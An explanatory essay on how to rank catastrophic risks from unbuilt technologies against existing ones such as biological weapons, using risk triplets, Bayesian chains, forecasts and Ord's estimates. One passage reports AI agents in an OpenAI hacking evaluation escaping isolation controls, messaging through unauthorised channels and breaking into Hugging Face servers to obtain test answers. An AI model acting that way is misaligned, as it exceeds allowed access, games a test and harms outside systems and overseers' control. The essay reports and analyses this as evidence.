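# Ranking risks from technologies that do not yet exist against existing catastrophic risks such as biological weapons

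## What it takes to rank two risks when one technology has not been built

Comparative risk assessment compares different dangers so that a government, a charitable funder or a research agency can decide which to spend on first. For dangers with a long record, such as floods, much of the work is counting past events and the damage they caused. The comparison is harder when one of the dangers comes from a technology that nobody has yet made to work. People have already used biological weapons, but nobody has made mirror bacteria (hypothetical cells whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural life) or an AI system that permanently escapes human control. An official with one budget still has to divide it among these dangers, and waiting for better evidence before spending on the unbuilt technologies is also a decision about how to divide it.

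United States law requires this comparison. Under the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency must coordinate an assessment that covers both kinds of danger. The definitions, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, are broad and include no number of deaths. An existential risk is "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". A global catastrophic risk is the risk of events that would significantly harm civilization, or set it back, on a global scale. Examples of threats include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, and accidents and attacks involving "emerging technologies".

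The department must report every ten years and include expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years. For individual threats, the U.S. Code requires separate figures for likelihood and consequences only "where reasonably feasible and credible". *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) was the first assessment under the Act. Its summary table puts the return period of a supervolcanic eruption at about 15,000 years, but calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and gives no figure.

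### What a risk consists of

The standard definition comes from engineering. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, treated a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario $s_i$, its probability $p_i$ and its damage $x_i$, and the risk is the whole set of them:

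$$R = \{(s_i, p_i, x_i)\}$$

Many people reduce risk to expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Kaplan and Garrick thought that was misleading. For example, if one risk has a 1% chance of causing a million deaths and another has a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a billion, both have an expected loss of 10,000 deaths. Someone may have good reasons to treat the two as equal, but they need more than the multiplication to justify it.

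Kaplan and Garrick preferred to represent a risk as a curve showing the probability of at least a given amount of damage. Two such curves can cross. If biological weapons are more likely to cause at least 100,000 deaths, but an unbuilt technology is more likely to cause at least a billion, neither risk is simply bigger. Reducing each curve to a single number forces a ranking, but Kaplan and Garrick warned that this discards a great deal of information. The curves are likely to cross in this comparison, because the case for worrying about unbuilt technologies usually rests on the most damaging outcomes.

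Listing the scenarios is also harder for an unbuilt technology. For an existing risk (one whose means of harm are already available, even if a catastrophe has never occurred), analysts can fill much of the list from things people have done or tried to do. For an unbuilt technology, they have to imagine most of it. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy for incomplete lists was to add a category, "other", for everything nobody has thought of, and give it its own probability. The main evidence about that category is that nothing in it has happened so far. This is reasonable evidence for a reactor design that has run for years, but it is very little help with a machine that has never operated. Willis and colleagues faced a version of this problem when they listed ways to reduce each danger. They entered "not applicable" under response and recovery for AI because the pathways and outcomes were too uncertain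 to plan for.

### Same threshold, same period, same countermeasures

Two risks can be ranked fairly only if their estimates measure the same thing, and published estimates often do not. The most obvious mismatch is in the threshold for a catastrophe. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (July 2025), 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (generalists with a measured record of accurate short-range forecasts) estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The tournament reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) used a much higher threshold. It defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of the world's population within five years, as Karger explained in the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what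 superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. In a population of about eight billion, that is roughly 800 million deaths, or 8,000 times the other threshold.

COVID-19 passed the lower bar many times over. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* expresses doubt that anything in recorded history clearly passed the higher one. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, quotes a passage from the government assessment that gives a still higher proposed cut-off for a global health catastrophe, a quarter of the population, or two billion people. Comparing the first study's probability for epidemics with the tournament's probability for AI therefore means comparing disasters of different sizes, and that difference alone will tend to make the epidemic look more likely.

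The forecasts also have to cover the same scenario. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same institute, set the threshold at either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damages and counted laboratory accidents as "human-caused". Its median forecast of 0.3% for 2028 could therefore easily be mistaken for a forecast about weapons alone.

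Then there is the period. The biosecurity forecasts are for a single year, while forecasts about AI often run to 2100. If a yearly risk of 0.3% stays constant, it adds up to about 20% over the 74 years from 2027 to 2100. So a reader who sees "0.3%" for one danger and "5%" for another may rank them the wrong way round. The conversion also works in reverse. For a cumulative probability $P$ over $n$ years, the constant yearly rate is

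$$r = 1 - (1 - P)^{1/n}$$

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses this formula to convert forecasts that run to 2100 into annual figures. A cumulative 30.1% over 77 years becomes about 0.46% a year.

Averaging a risk over a century assumes a constant rate, which fits an unbuilt technology badly. The risk from mirror bacteria is zero until somebody makes them, and it could then jump. A yearly average would be too high for the years before that and too low for the years after. It also helps to separate the chance that a technology is built from the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it is. To use invented figures, if there is a 10% chance that someone builds it by 2050, and a 20% chance of catastrophe by then if they do, the risk by 2050 is 2%. The 20% is a conditional forecast because it assumes the technology is built, so it does not belong in a table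 next to an unconditional figure for a weapon that already exists.

Countermeasures can change a risk estimate about as much as the technology does. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts to suppose that AI enabled half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk rose from 0.3% to 1.25%. When they also assumed safeguards on the AI models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material, the estimate fell by about a factor of three, to 0.4%.

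Kaplan and Garrick treat the ocean as a hazard and note that the risk of crossing it depends on whether one goes by rowboat or by liner. Their rough formula divides hazard by safeguards, and they count awareness of a danger as a safeguard. Past attacks with biological weapons took place in a world with police, medicine and treaties, so any frequency drawn from them already reflects those protections. An estimate for an unbuilt technology may assume no protections, if the estimator asks what would happen if someone released it tomorrow, or very strong ones, if the estimator expects governments to react in time. Not building the technology is a protection available only in the unbuilt case, and the estimator should state whether the estimate assumes people will choose it.

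Deciding where to spend money takes more than a fair ranking of the risks. Kaplan and Garrick argued that nobody can judge a risk apart from the costs and benefits of the available options. A smaller risk may deserve the money if it is much cheaper to reduce.

### Degrees of existence

Comparing these risks takes three categories, because "here" and "hypothetical" are too coarse. In the first, the harm has already happened. In 2001, for example, someone posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and senators, and five people died. In the second, the harm has not happened but the means to cause it exist, as with a deliberate global pandemic. In the third, the means do not yet exist, as with mirror bacteria and AI beyond human control.

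Biological weapons appear in two of those places at once, which causes much confusion. Their record consists of attacks like the anthrax letters, which killed five people, but they appear on lists of global catastrophic risks because they might cause a pandemic, which nobody has done on purpose. Getting from five deaths to 100,000, let alone 800 million, takes a large inference. Willis and colleagues found strong evidence that natural pandemics will become more frequent, but little evidence for assessing a pandemic from an engineered pathogen or a laboratory accident. They also found little empirical evidence for AI. The "existing" risk is therefore also unrealised at the catastrophic end, though it is easier to study in one respect, because nobody has to estimate whether the means will ever exist.

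Pielke, a political scientist, instead sorts disasters by how prepared people are for them, into familiar, emergent and extraordinary ones. He classes epidemics as emergent and asteroid impacts as extraordinary, even though past impacts have left a geological record. He argues that experts give too much attention to familiar disasters. That may be right, but it would show only that other dangers are neglected, and a neglected danger can still be improbable.

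The boundary between these categories also moves, sometimes quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, programs that pursue a task over many steps on their own, with reduced safeguards and behind controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents, without instruction from any human, got around the controls, exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

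OpenAI called this a "warning shot". It is better evidence than a thought experiment, but it is still only a precursor of the feared event. The agents were trying to get the answers to a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Once OpenAI's staff understood what was happening, they began to stop the evaluation runs, and they later locked away the model mainly responsible. Those steps would fail if an AI were beyond human control.

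Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes a 91-page analysis by two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. OpenAI asked them to examine only events between July 7 and July 13, although its own timeline dates the first unauthorised message to May 12. The public account of events before and after that week comes mostly from OpenAI.

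The early steps in the scenario, in which agents escape confinement without being instructed to, were only a prediction before the incident and now have a documented case. The later steps, in which people try and fail to regain control and harm passes any of the thresholds above, had not happened by June and still have not. Counting the break-in as a full loss of control would repeat the mistake of counting the anthrax letters as a pandemic.

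### Where the probability comes from

One way to get a probability is to count past cases. In *Probabilities for potential precursors of existential risk* (2024), the forecasting group Samotsvety counted four natural pandemics in the last hundred years with deaths on the order of a million or more, which implies a 33.5% chance of at least one in the next ten years. Another way is to build a model. Reactor engineers, for example, trace the chains of failures that could lead to an accident and combine the failure rates of the components. The last way is to ask people for their judgement. Six of Samotsvety's forecasters gave estimates between 10% and 30% for the same pandemic question, and their combined estimate was 22%.

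An unbuilt technology has no past cases to count, and a model of its risks has few tested components to draw on, so ranking those risks depends mostly on judgement. Risk assessors disagree about whether judgement is enough. Some hold that every danger can be placed on a single probability scale, and that probabilities are meant for situations where data are scarce. Others reply that a number with no evidence behind it is not a measurement, and that a risk known only through such numbers cannot be ranked. Some would rather compare the consequences and the quality of the evidence, and leave out probabilities. Others argue that irreversible harm should decide the ranking, whatever its probability.

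## The view that every risk belongs on one probability scale

Whether an event that has never happened can have a probability depends on how probability is defined. If a probability is a frequency, such an event has no past cases to count, so it cannot be ranked. People who want every risk on one scale use the other common definition, the Bayesian one, in which a probability measures how strongly someone believes something given their evidence. That evidence does not have to include earlier cases of the event, so the definition covers mirror bacteria as well as floods. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published claims about existential hazards and found that the Bayesian definition dominates the field.

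Suppose, with invented figures, that a biologist thinks there is a 10% chance that someone will make mirror bacteria within 25 years. A laboratory then announces a step towards making them. She judges that such an announcement is four times as likely if someone will make the bacteria in that time than if no one will. By Bayes' theorem, she should multiply her odds by four, from 1:9 to 4:9, which raises the probability to about 31%. She has a good reason to change her estimate even though nobody has made a mirror bacterium.

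The weak point is the 10% she started from. With plenty of evidence, two people who start from very different figures end up close together. Beard and colleagues point out that evidence about existential hazards is sparse, which makes the starting figure disproportionately important. They argue that the figure is not arbitrary, because anyone who states a probability has to give reasons for it, which other people can then challenge.

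### Dividing a budget already implies a ranking

The best argument for a single scale is that anyone who divides a budget between the risks has to compare them. Suppose an official spends $90 million on defence against biological attack and $10 million on preventing mirror bacteria, and says that nobody can put a number on the risk from mirror bacteria. She could have moved another $10 million to preventing them. If she thinks that sum would remove the same fraction of either risk, and that the two catastrophes would be equally bad, her decision not to move it makes sense only if she thinks the attack is at least as likely. She has therefore implicitly compared the two probabilities.

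Her colleagues can challenge her comparison only if she states it. If she writes down 1% and 0.5%, they can ask where the figures came from and whether they fit her other beliefs. Forecasters can also score parts of a stated estimate within a few years, for example by checking whether anyone has built the technology by the date she gave.

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, put numbers on these risks in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He said in a podcast episode that it would be "almost irresponsible" to write a whole book about them and describe them only in words (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *#72*). A reader told that a risk is "serious" cannot tell whether the author means one in a million, which may be enough to justify wearing a seat belt, or something far higher.

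A common scale also lets people who know about different dangers work separately. A commenter on Eevee's (2022) forum thread, *Is transformative AI the biggest existential risk?*, compared this to a coin and a die. If one person reports that a coin has two sides and a stranger reports that a die has six, anyone can work out that tails is likelier than rolling a one. Eevee replied that coins and dice are simple mathematical objects, while estimates of existential risk depend on "sketchy numerical assumptions". That is a fair objection to the quality of the estimates, but an official who has to divide funding will still use some assumptions.

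The argument from forced choice does have a limit. Spending reveals a ranking of the things money can buy, which may differ from a ranking of the risks. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, write the expected value of an action $a$ per unit of cost as

$$ECE(a) = \frac{P_0 - P_a}{C_a}\,X$$

where $P_0$ is the probability of catastrophe without the action, $P_a$ the probability with it, $C_a$ the cost and $X$ the severity. If all the catastrophes are equally severe, $X$ drops out of the comparison. The official may therefore favour biological defence because good projects there are cheap, even if she thinks mirror bacteria are the bigger danger. Nobody can read her beliefs about the risks from her budget without also knowing what she believes about costs.

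Baum and Barrett describe the resulting choice as a knapsack problem, in which a traveller must fill a bag of fixed size with the most valuable set of items. The most valuable single item may be so bulky that two smaller ones are worth more together. Similarly, the most valuable project on a funder's list may not belong in the best overall programme. The funder still needs a probability for each risk to make this choice. Beard and colleagues also hold that setting priorities requires quantification.

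### Multiplying along a chain

The method first fixes the outcome and the period. For example, Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe does not conflict with the 1 in 2 chance that the astronomer Martin Rees gave in 2003 for the collapse of civilisation. Rees also counted collapses from which people might recover, as Ord says in Oxford Alumni's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*.

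The choice of period can change the ranking. One commenter in the thread that Eevee started named nuclear war as the biggest existential risk over one to three years, AI over four to twenty years, and dangers that nobody has yet imagined for the second half of the century.

With those two things settled, the estimator breaks the unbuilt risk into steps that must all happen. Somebody builds the technology in time, it gets released or escapes control, and the harm passes the threshold. Multiplying the probability of the first step by conditional forecasts for the other two gives the probability of the whole chain:

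$$P = P(\text{built}) \times P(\text{released} \mid \text{built}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{released})$$

Analysts already use such chains for existing risks. Beard and colleagues describe several estimates of the risk that influenza research will start a pandemic. These estimates combine the chance that someone catches the virus in a laboratory with the chance that biosecurity then fails. Another estimate divides the path to nuclear war into four successive steps of a crisis like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962.

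Here is a full comparison, with figures invented to show the arithmetic. The outcome is the death of a tenth of humanity and the period is the next 25 years. For the unbuilt technology, suppose there is a 50% chance that someone builds it, a 10% chance that it then gets out, and a 20% chance that a release reaches the threshold:

$$0.5 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.01 = 1\%$$

For biological attack, suppose a yearly chance of 0.3% that an attack kills more than 100,000 people. Over 25 years that comes to

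$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{25} \approx 7.2\%$$

Most such attacks would kill far less than a tenth of humanity. If 5% of them killed a tenth or more, the risk would be 7.2% × 5%, or about 0.36%. The risk from the unbuilt technology is nearly three times as high, so it ranks first.

If the last link of the first chain is 5% instead of 20% and the other figures stay the same, the product falls to 0.25% and the attack ranks first. The same is true for any value below about 7%. So two people can agree about how soon the technology will arrive and how likely it is to escape, and still rank the risks in opposite orders because they disagree about this one number. It is also the number they know least about. They can visit laboratories to judge whether someone is close to building the technology, but there have been no releases whose death tolls they could check.

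Defenders of the method would count this as a success, because the two people can now see exactly what they disagree about. The success is limited, since they have gained no new evidence about the disagreement.

If the estimate covers 25 years and someone builds the technology in year 20, it has only five years to escape, so the probability of the chain's second link depends on when the first one happens as well as whether it does. A chain also covers only one route to disaster. If the technology's owner could cause a catastrophe by using it deliberately, without it ever escaping, that route needs its own chain, and the estimator has to combine the two without counting any scenario twice.

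The same figures can illustrate Baum and Barrett's formula. In the original version of the example, suppose one $20 million project would cut the unbuilt technology's risk from 1% to 0.9%, and another $20 million project would cut the risk of an attack from 0.36% to 0.18%. The second project removes almost twice as much risk, although it addresses the smaller risk.

### A survey at Oxford in 2008

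People have published rankings of this kind for years. At a July 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford, participants gave their best guesses about disasters before 2100 in an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the median answers for three levels of harm. The table lists the main medians beside Ord's 2020 estimates for existential catastrophe, which he defines as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

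| Risk | 2008 survey: at least 1 million dead | 2008 survey: at least 1 billion dead | 2008 survey: extinction | *The Precipice*: existential catastrophe within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% | no separate figure |
| AI (superintelligent in 2008, "unaligned" in 2020) | 10% | 5% | 5% | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% | 1 in 30 |
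| Nuclear war | 30% | 10% | 1% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |

People then took molecular nanotechnology, or machines that would build things molecule by molecule, very seriously. *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a book chapter from the same year, dismissed most nanotechnology as a global threat but said that molecular manufacturing might pose "several risks of global scope and high probability".

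The respondents ranked two unbuilt technologies, nanotechnology weapons and AI, as the most likely causes of extinction, at 5% each. They ranked engineered pandemics above both as a cause of a million deaths. Dividing each risk's median for extinction by its median for a billion deaths gives a rough idea of why. The ratio was 1 for AI, a half for nanotechnology weapons, a fifth for engineered pandemics and a hundredth for natural ones. The respondents seem to have thought that an AI disaster big enough to kill a billion people would kill everyone. That belief, which concerns the last link in the chain, put AI level with nanotechnology weapons for extinction.

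Sandberg and Bostrom rightly said that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt". They excluded blank answers, but some respondents may have left a blank to mean zero, and counting those blanks as zeros would have lowered some of the medians. They also suspected that the availability heuristic, the habit of judging things likely because examples come easily to mind, had influenced the answers. The conference programme had included talks on AI and molecular manufacturing, which may have made those risks come to mind more easily.

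One of the survey's forecasts can already be checked. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a natural pandemic killing at least a million people by 2100. If COVID-19 was natural, which investigators still dispute, one happened within twelve years. A single event is weak evidence about whether 60% was right, but past pandemics suggest that it was too low. Samotsvety counted four such pandemics in a century, which would imply about a 98% chance over the survey's 92 years. Even three would imply 94%. The respondents may have been careless about the one kind of disaster on the list with a good historical record, but critics can make that complaint only because the respondents gave a number.

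### Ord's table and his revisions

Ord's numbers are his own estimates, made after years of work on the subject. He separated what specialists could measure, such as the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth, from his own judgement of what would follow. The figures in the table are judgements of this kind, and he told Wiblin and colleagues that the evidence in the book was not enough to oblige a reader to accept them.

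Ord's 10% estimate for AI is the product of two probabilities. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20% chance that they would then lose control of their future. Someone who accepts the second probability but is now certain that such a system will be created would get 20%. Ord rated the risk from engineered pandemics far higher than the risk from natural ones, mainly because somebody may be trying to make an engineered disease as destructive as possible.

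He also assumed that people would respond to these dangers. The total risk in his table is 1 in 6, but he thought it would be about 1 in 3 if the world mostly kept ignoring them. A reader judging how much protection is worthwhile should probably start from the higher figure, since the lower one already includes the effect of some protection.

The remaining entries include asteroids at 1 in a million, supervolcanoes at 1 in 10,000, and climate change and other environmental damage at 1 in 1,000 each. Together with nuclear war and natural pandemics, they add up to roughly 0.3%. Nearly all of the 1 in 6 therefore comes from AI, engineered pandemics and two catch-all entries, "unforeseen" risks at 1 in 30 and "other" risks from human activity at 1 in 50. These entries have the least evidence behind them, and the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord on that ground.

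Ord revisited his table of risk estimates in a February 2024 talk, published as *The Precipice Revisited*. He said the risk from climate change had fallen because countries were on course to emit less than the worst scenarios assumed and scientists were more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. He said nuclear risk had risen after Russia invaded Ukraine, as the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was about to expire and funding for work on nuclear peace was collapsing.

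He said the picture was mixed for pandemics and AI. Scientists had produced COVID-19 vaccines within a year, but risky research on pathogens continued and language models might help people make weapons. In AI, companies had moved from game-playing agents, trained to defeat opponents, to language models that do not inherently pursue goals. The companies were also competing more intensely, while governments had begun to take notice.

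Ord gave no new numbers. He said he had rounded most of the old ones to the nearest factor of ten and that none had changed by that much. The effects of a war in Europe and a likely new arms race were therefore too small to show up in the table. Climate change and nuclear war had both been put at 1 in 1,000, and his comments in effect ranked one above the other, though he left both figures unchanged. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, he doubted that self-improving AI systems would set off an intelligence explosion. People who agree might lower the second link in his AI estimate, because they would expect more time to notice and respond to trouble.

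### What became of the nanotechnology entry

Nanotechnology tied for first place in 2008 but has almost disappeared from the rankings since. After the 5% from Oxford, Aird's (2020) database of published existential risk estimates lists a 0.01% chance, given by Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong in 2015, that nanotechnology would end civilisation or human life within a century. Ord included nanotechnology in his "other" entry, a combined 1 in 50 that also covers dystopian governments, microbes from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. He didn't mention it in his 2024 talk.

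The 2008 estimate ran to 2100, so nobody has shown it to be wrong, and a Bayesian should lower the probability of a technology as the years pass without much progress towards it. The change therefore does not prove that such rankings are worthless. But there is no record of why the number changed. Different people gave the three figures, and none of the published entries splits the nanotechnology risk into links in a causal chain. A reader cannot tell whether people came to think that molecular factories were further off or that the weapons would be less deadly, or just lost interest. A funder who had followed the extinction column in 2008 would have treated nanotechnology weapons as more than twice as big a danger as engineered pandemics, and would have had no stated reasoning to check when opinion changed.

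### False precision, and ranking with ranges

Critics usually complain that these numbers look like measurements. *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk*, a blog post, objects that giving any estimate implies having some means of making one. Some estimators openly acknowledge this problem. Aird's database quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano saying of his own 10% estimate for AI, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number."

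Ord defends numerical probabilities by arguing that words are worse, since "grave risk" could mean anything from 1% to 99%. The blog post replies that people ought to be about that uncertain, which would make "grave risk" the more honest description. This reply works only if nobody has to choose between risks. An official who puts both dangers at 1% to 99% has no reason to prioritise either, and will have to divide the money on some other basis.

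A better reply is that people can give ranges, and ranges can be ranked too. In the invented example, the estimates were 1% for the unbuilt technology and 0.36% for the attack. Suppose the estimator is 90% sure that each figure is within a factor of three of what a much better-informed person would say. The ranges, 0.33% to 3% and 0.12% to 1.1%, overlap, but if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the unbuilt technology still has about an 86% chance of being the bigger risk. That chance drops to 70% with a factor of ten and 60% with a factor of a hundred. The ranking becomes gradually less reliable as the ranges widen, and at 60% a funder would do better to compare what it would cost to reduce each risk.

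The real dispute is therefore over how wide the ranges should be. Ord writes in a caption that each of his figures "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". Aird (2020), in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found that surprisingly confident for this subject. Beard and colleagues report a much larger gap in the influenza research mentioned above, where two sets of authors used the same simple model of the same risk and got answers more than seven orders of magnitude apart. Because the model was the same, the gap must come from their inputs. That research was already under way, so even estimates of existing risks can have wide ranges.

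Errors may not be equally likely in both directions. Aird points out that a high estimate can easily be a hundred times too high, but it cannot be a hundred times too low. Of the risks in Ord's table, this applies most to AI, which he estimates at 1 in 10.

Ord says in his caption that his estimates could be off by a factor of three. He estimates that AI and engineered pandemics are each more than 300 times as likely as natural pandemics to cause an existential catastrophe, so errors of that size could not rank natural pandemics above either. But his estimates for AI and engineered pandemics, his two largest named risks, differ by only a factor of three, so either could be the larger risk.

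Aird's database also contains much lower estimates by James Fodor, who wrote a critique of the book. Fodor put AI at 0.05% and engineered pandemics at 0.0002%, about 200 and 17,000 times lower than Ord's estimates, but he still ranked AI higher. This is weak evidence that the ranking is more robust than the probabilities, because Fodor was responding directly to Ord's figures and said that nobody should take his own very seriously. He also estimated existential catastrophe for AI but only extinction for pandemics, so the two numbers measure different outcomes.

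## The view that a risk without evidence cannot be ranked

Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is about 200 times as high as James Fodor's. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that forecasters will disagree by this much when they have no evidence, and that governments should not act on any of their estimates. They accept that a unique event can have a probability and don't mind researchers or companies making such forecasts, but they object to a government relying on a probability of human extinction from AI that nobody can justify to a person who doubts it. If no estimate for AI can be justified in this way, an official cannot put AI on the same scale as biological weapons.

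### Past cases, theory and judgement

A forecaster can try to persuade a doubter with past cases. Car insurers take a base rate from a reference class, such as drivers in the same city. Another set of drivers might give an estimate 20% higher or lower, which is close enough for an insurer. Choosing a reference class is harder in politics. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, noted that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also concede that no reference class is ever clearly correct, so AI differs from car accidents only in degree.

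A forecaster without past cases can try to deduce a probability from a theory. Narayanan and Kapoor accept such an estimate for a catastrophic asteroid impact, although nobody has ever witnessed one. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how the frequency falls as the energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. They can then use data from nuclear weapons tests and some physics to work out how big an impact would throw up enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Both steps concern a purely physical system, whereas the unknowns with AI are technical progress and how people govern it. Some researchers have estimated the computing power that human-level AI would need by assuming that it matches the human brain's, but that assumption is much shakier than the asteroid physics and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

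The asteroid figure also leaves out any attempt to deflect the asteroid. A reader commenting under the essay pointed out that AI has no equivalent baseline. AI doesn't exist without human activity, and companies make their systems more controllable as part of making them sell. Any probability for AI therefore includes a guess about how much safety work people will do.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster who uses the remaining method, judgement, still needs past cases or theory to work from, and only avoids having to explain how she used them. They cite a tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, yet their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI still differed by a factor of 100.

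### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

People often trust an unexplained forecast because the forecaster has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record is no help with very rare events, and they illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters, F and G. The events F and G forecast have true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that he says 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so he would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of scoring better than G.

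Suppose a forecaster gives an event the probability $q$. Under the logarithmic score she gets $\ln q$ if it happens and $\ln(1-q)$ if it doesn't, and scores closer to zero are better. The Brier score is $(q-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Here is how F and G would do on a single event whose true probability is 0.5%:

| | F says 0.5% | G says 1% |
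|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score if it doesn't happen | −0.005 | −0.010 |
| Logarithmic score if it happens | −5.30 | −4.61 |
| Brier score if it doesn't happen | 0.000025 | 0.0001 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.990 | 0.980 |

F usually wins by a tiny amount and occasionally loses by a larger one. On average she scores better by about 0.0015 under the logarithmic score and 0.000025 under the Brier score. Only one event in a hundred gives her an advantage, because both forecasters state the true probability on the others. Luck affects scores far more on those other events. Under the logarithmic score, someone who correctly says 70% scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't.

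The number of forecasts needed to distinguish an advantage from luck grows with the inverse square of that advantage. If G's minimum forecast is $\varepsilon$, F's average advantage over all events is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$ under the logarithmic score, so the number of forecasts needed grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$. Under the Brier score, the advantage is proportional to $\varepsilon^3$ and the number grows as $1/\varepsilon^6$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, these rates give the essay's figures of about a hundred million forecasts for the logarithmic score and about a trillion for the Brier score. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

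That conclusion is too strong. The numbers are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so chance affects their scores separately. If they forecast the same events, their scores would be identical on 99 out of every 100, and chance on those events would not affect the comparison. On the essay's other assumptions, roughly 100,000 forecasts would then be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events rarer than 1%, and an examiner could use those alone by counting how many of 1,000 events to which G gave 1% happened. About ten would happen if G were right, but in this example about five would.

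The method is much harder to apply to smaller risks. To rule out a probability of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, an examiner would need about 30,000 comparable events, none of which happened. She would also have to assume that skill with ordinary rare events carries over to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this. They would not believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. Their objection is the better of the two, and it does not depend on the scoring arithmetic.

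G's habit is also realistic. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, a blog post, describes a man who puts the chance of a huge eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years at 5%, because 99% confidence that it won't happen would seem arrogant. The scientific estimate is around 1 in 14,000. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% and is wrong, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to overestimate. But some estimates that look too high are correct. A person who thinks the right figure is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in a million should say about 1 in 200, the average of the two.

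### What a government owes the people it restricts

Narayanan and Kapoor want more from a forecast than accuracy because they hold that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think that if a government stops companies from releasing open AI models, which anyone can download and modify, a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10% does not justify the decision to the people who would have benefited. They want governments to reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

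*AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, repeats the argument against probabilities and lists policies that Narayanan and Kapoor thought would help whatever happens with AI. These include early warning systems, research on AI risks and legal protection for whistleblowers. They also recommended, more cautiously, promoting competition and open models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Unlike the other policies, this one makes sense only to someone who thinks loss of control is fairly unlikely, and they give no estimate of that likelihood that a doubter could check.

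The 2025 essay also defines a speculative risk as one where the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 fit this definition in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements settled the question. Nuclear war does not fit, because more observation is unlikely to show whether it will happen. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers did not intend, by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. But whether a risk is speculative doesn't determine whether it can be ranked, because a speculative risk can have a well-founded probability, as YR4 did, and a risk that is not speculative can lack one.

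By 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan were writing more about which government actions need special justification. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) names three features that make an intervention extraordinary: it restricts an activity before anyone has shown harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger its justification must be. Kapoor and Narayanan don't rule out precaution, and they consider a voluntary scheme for testing models before release a fairly mild intervention.

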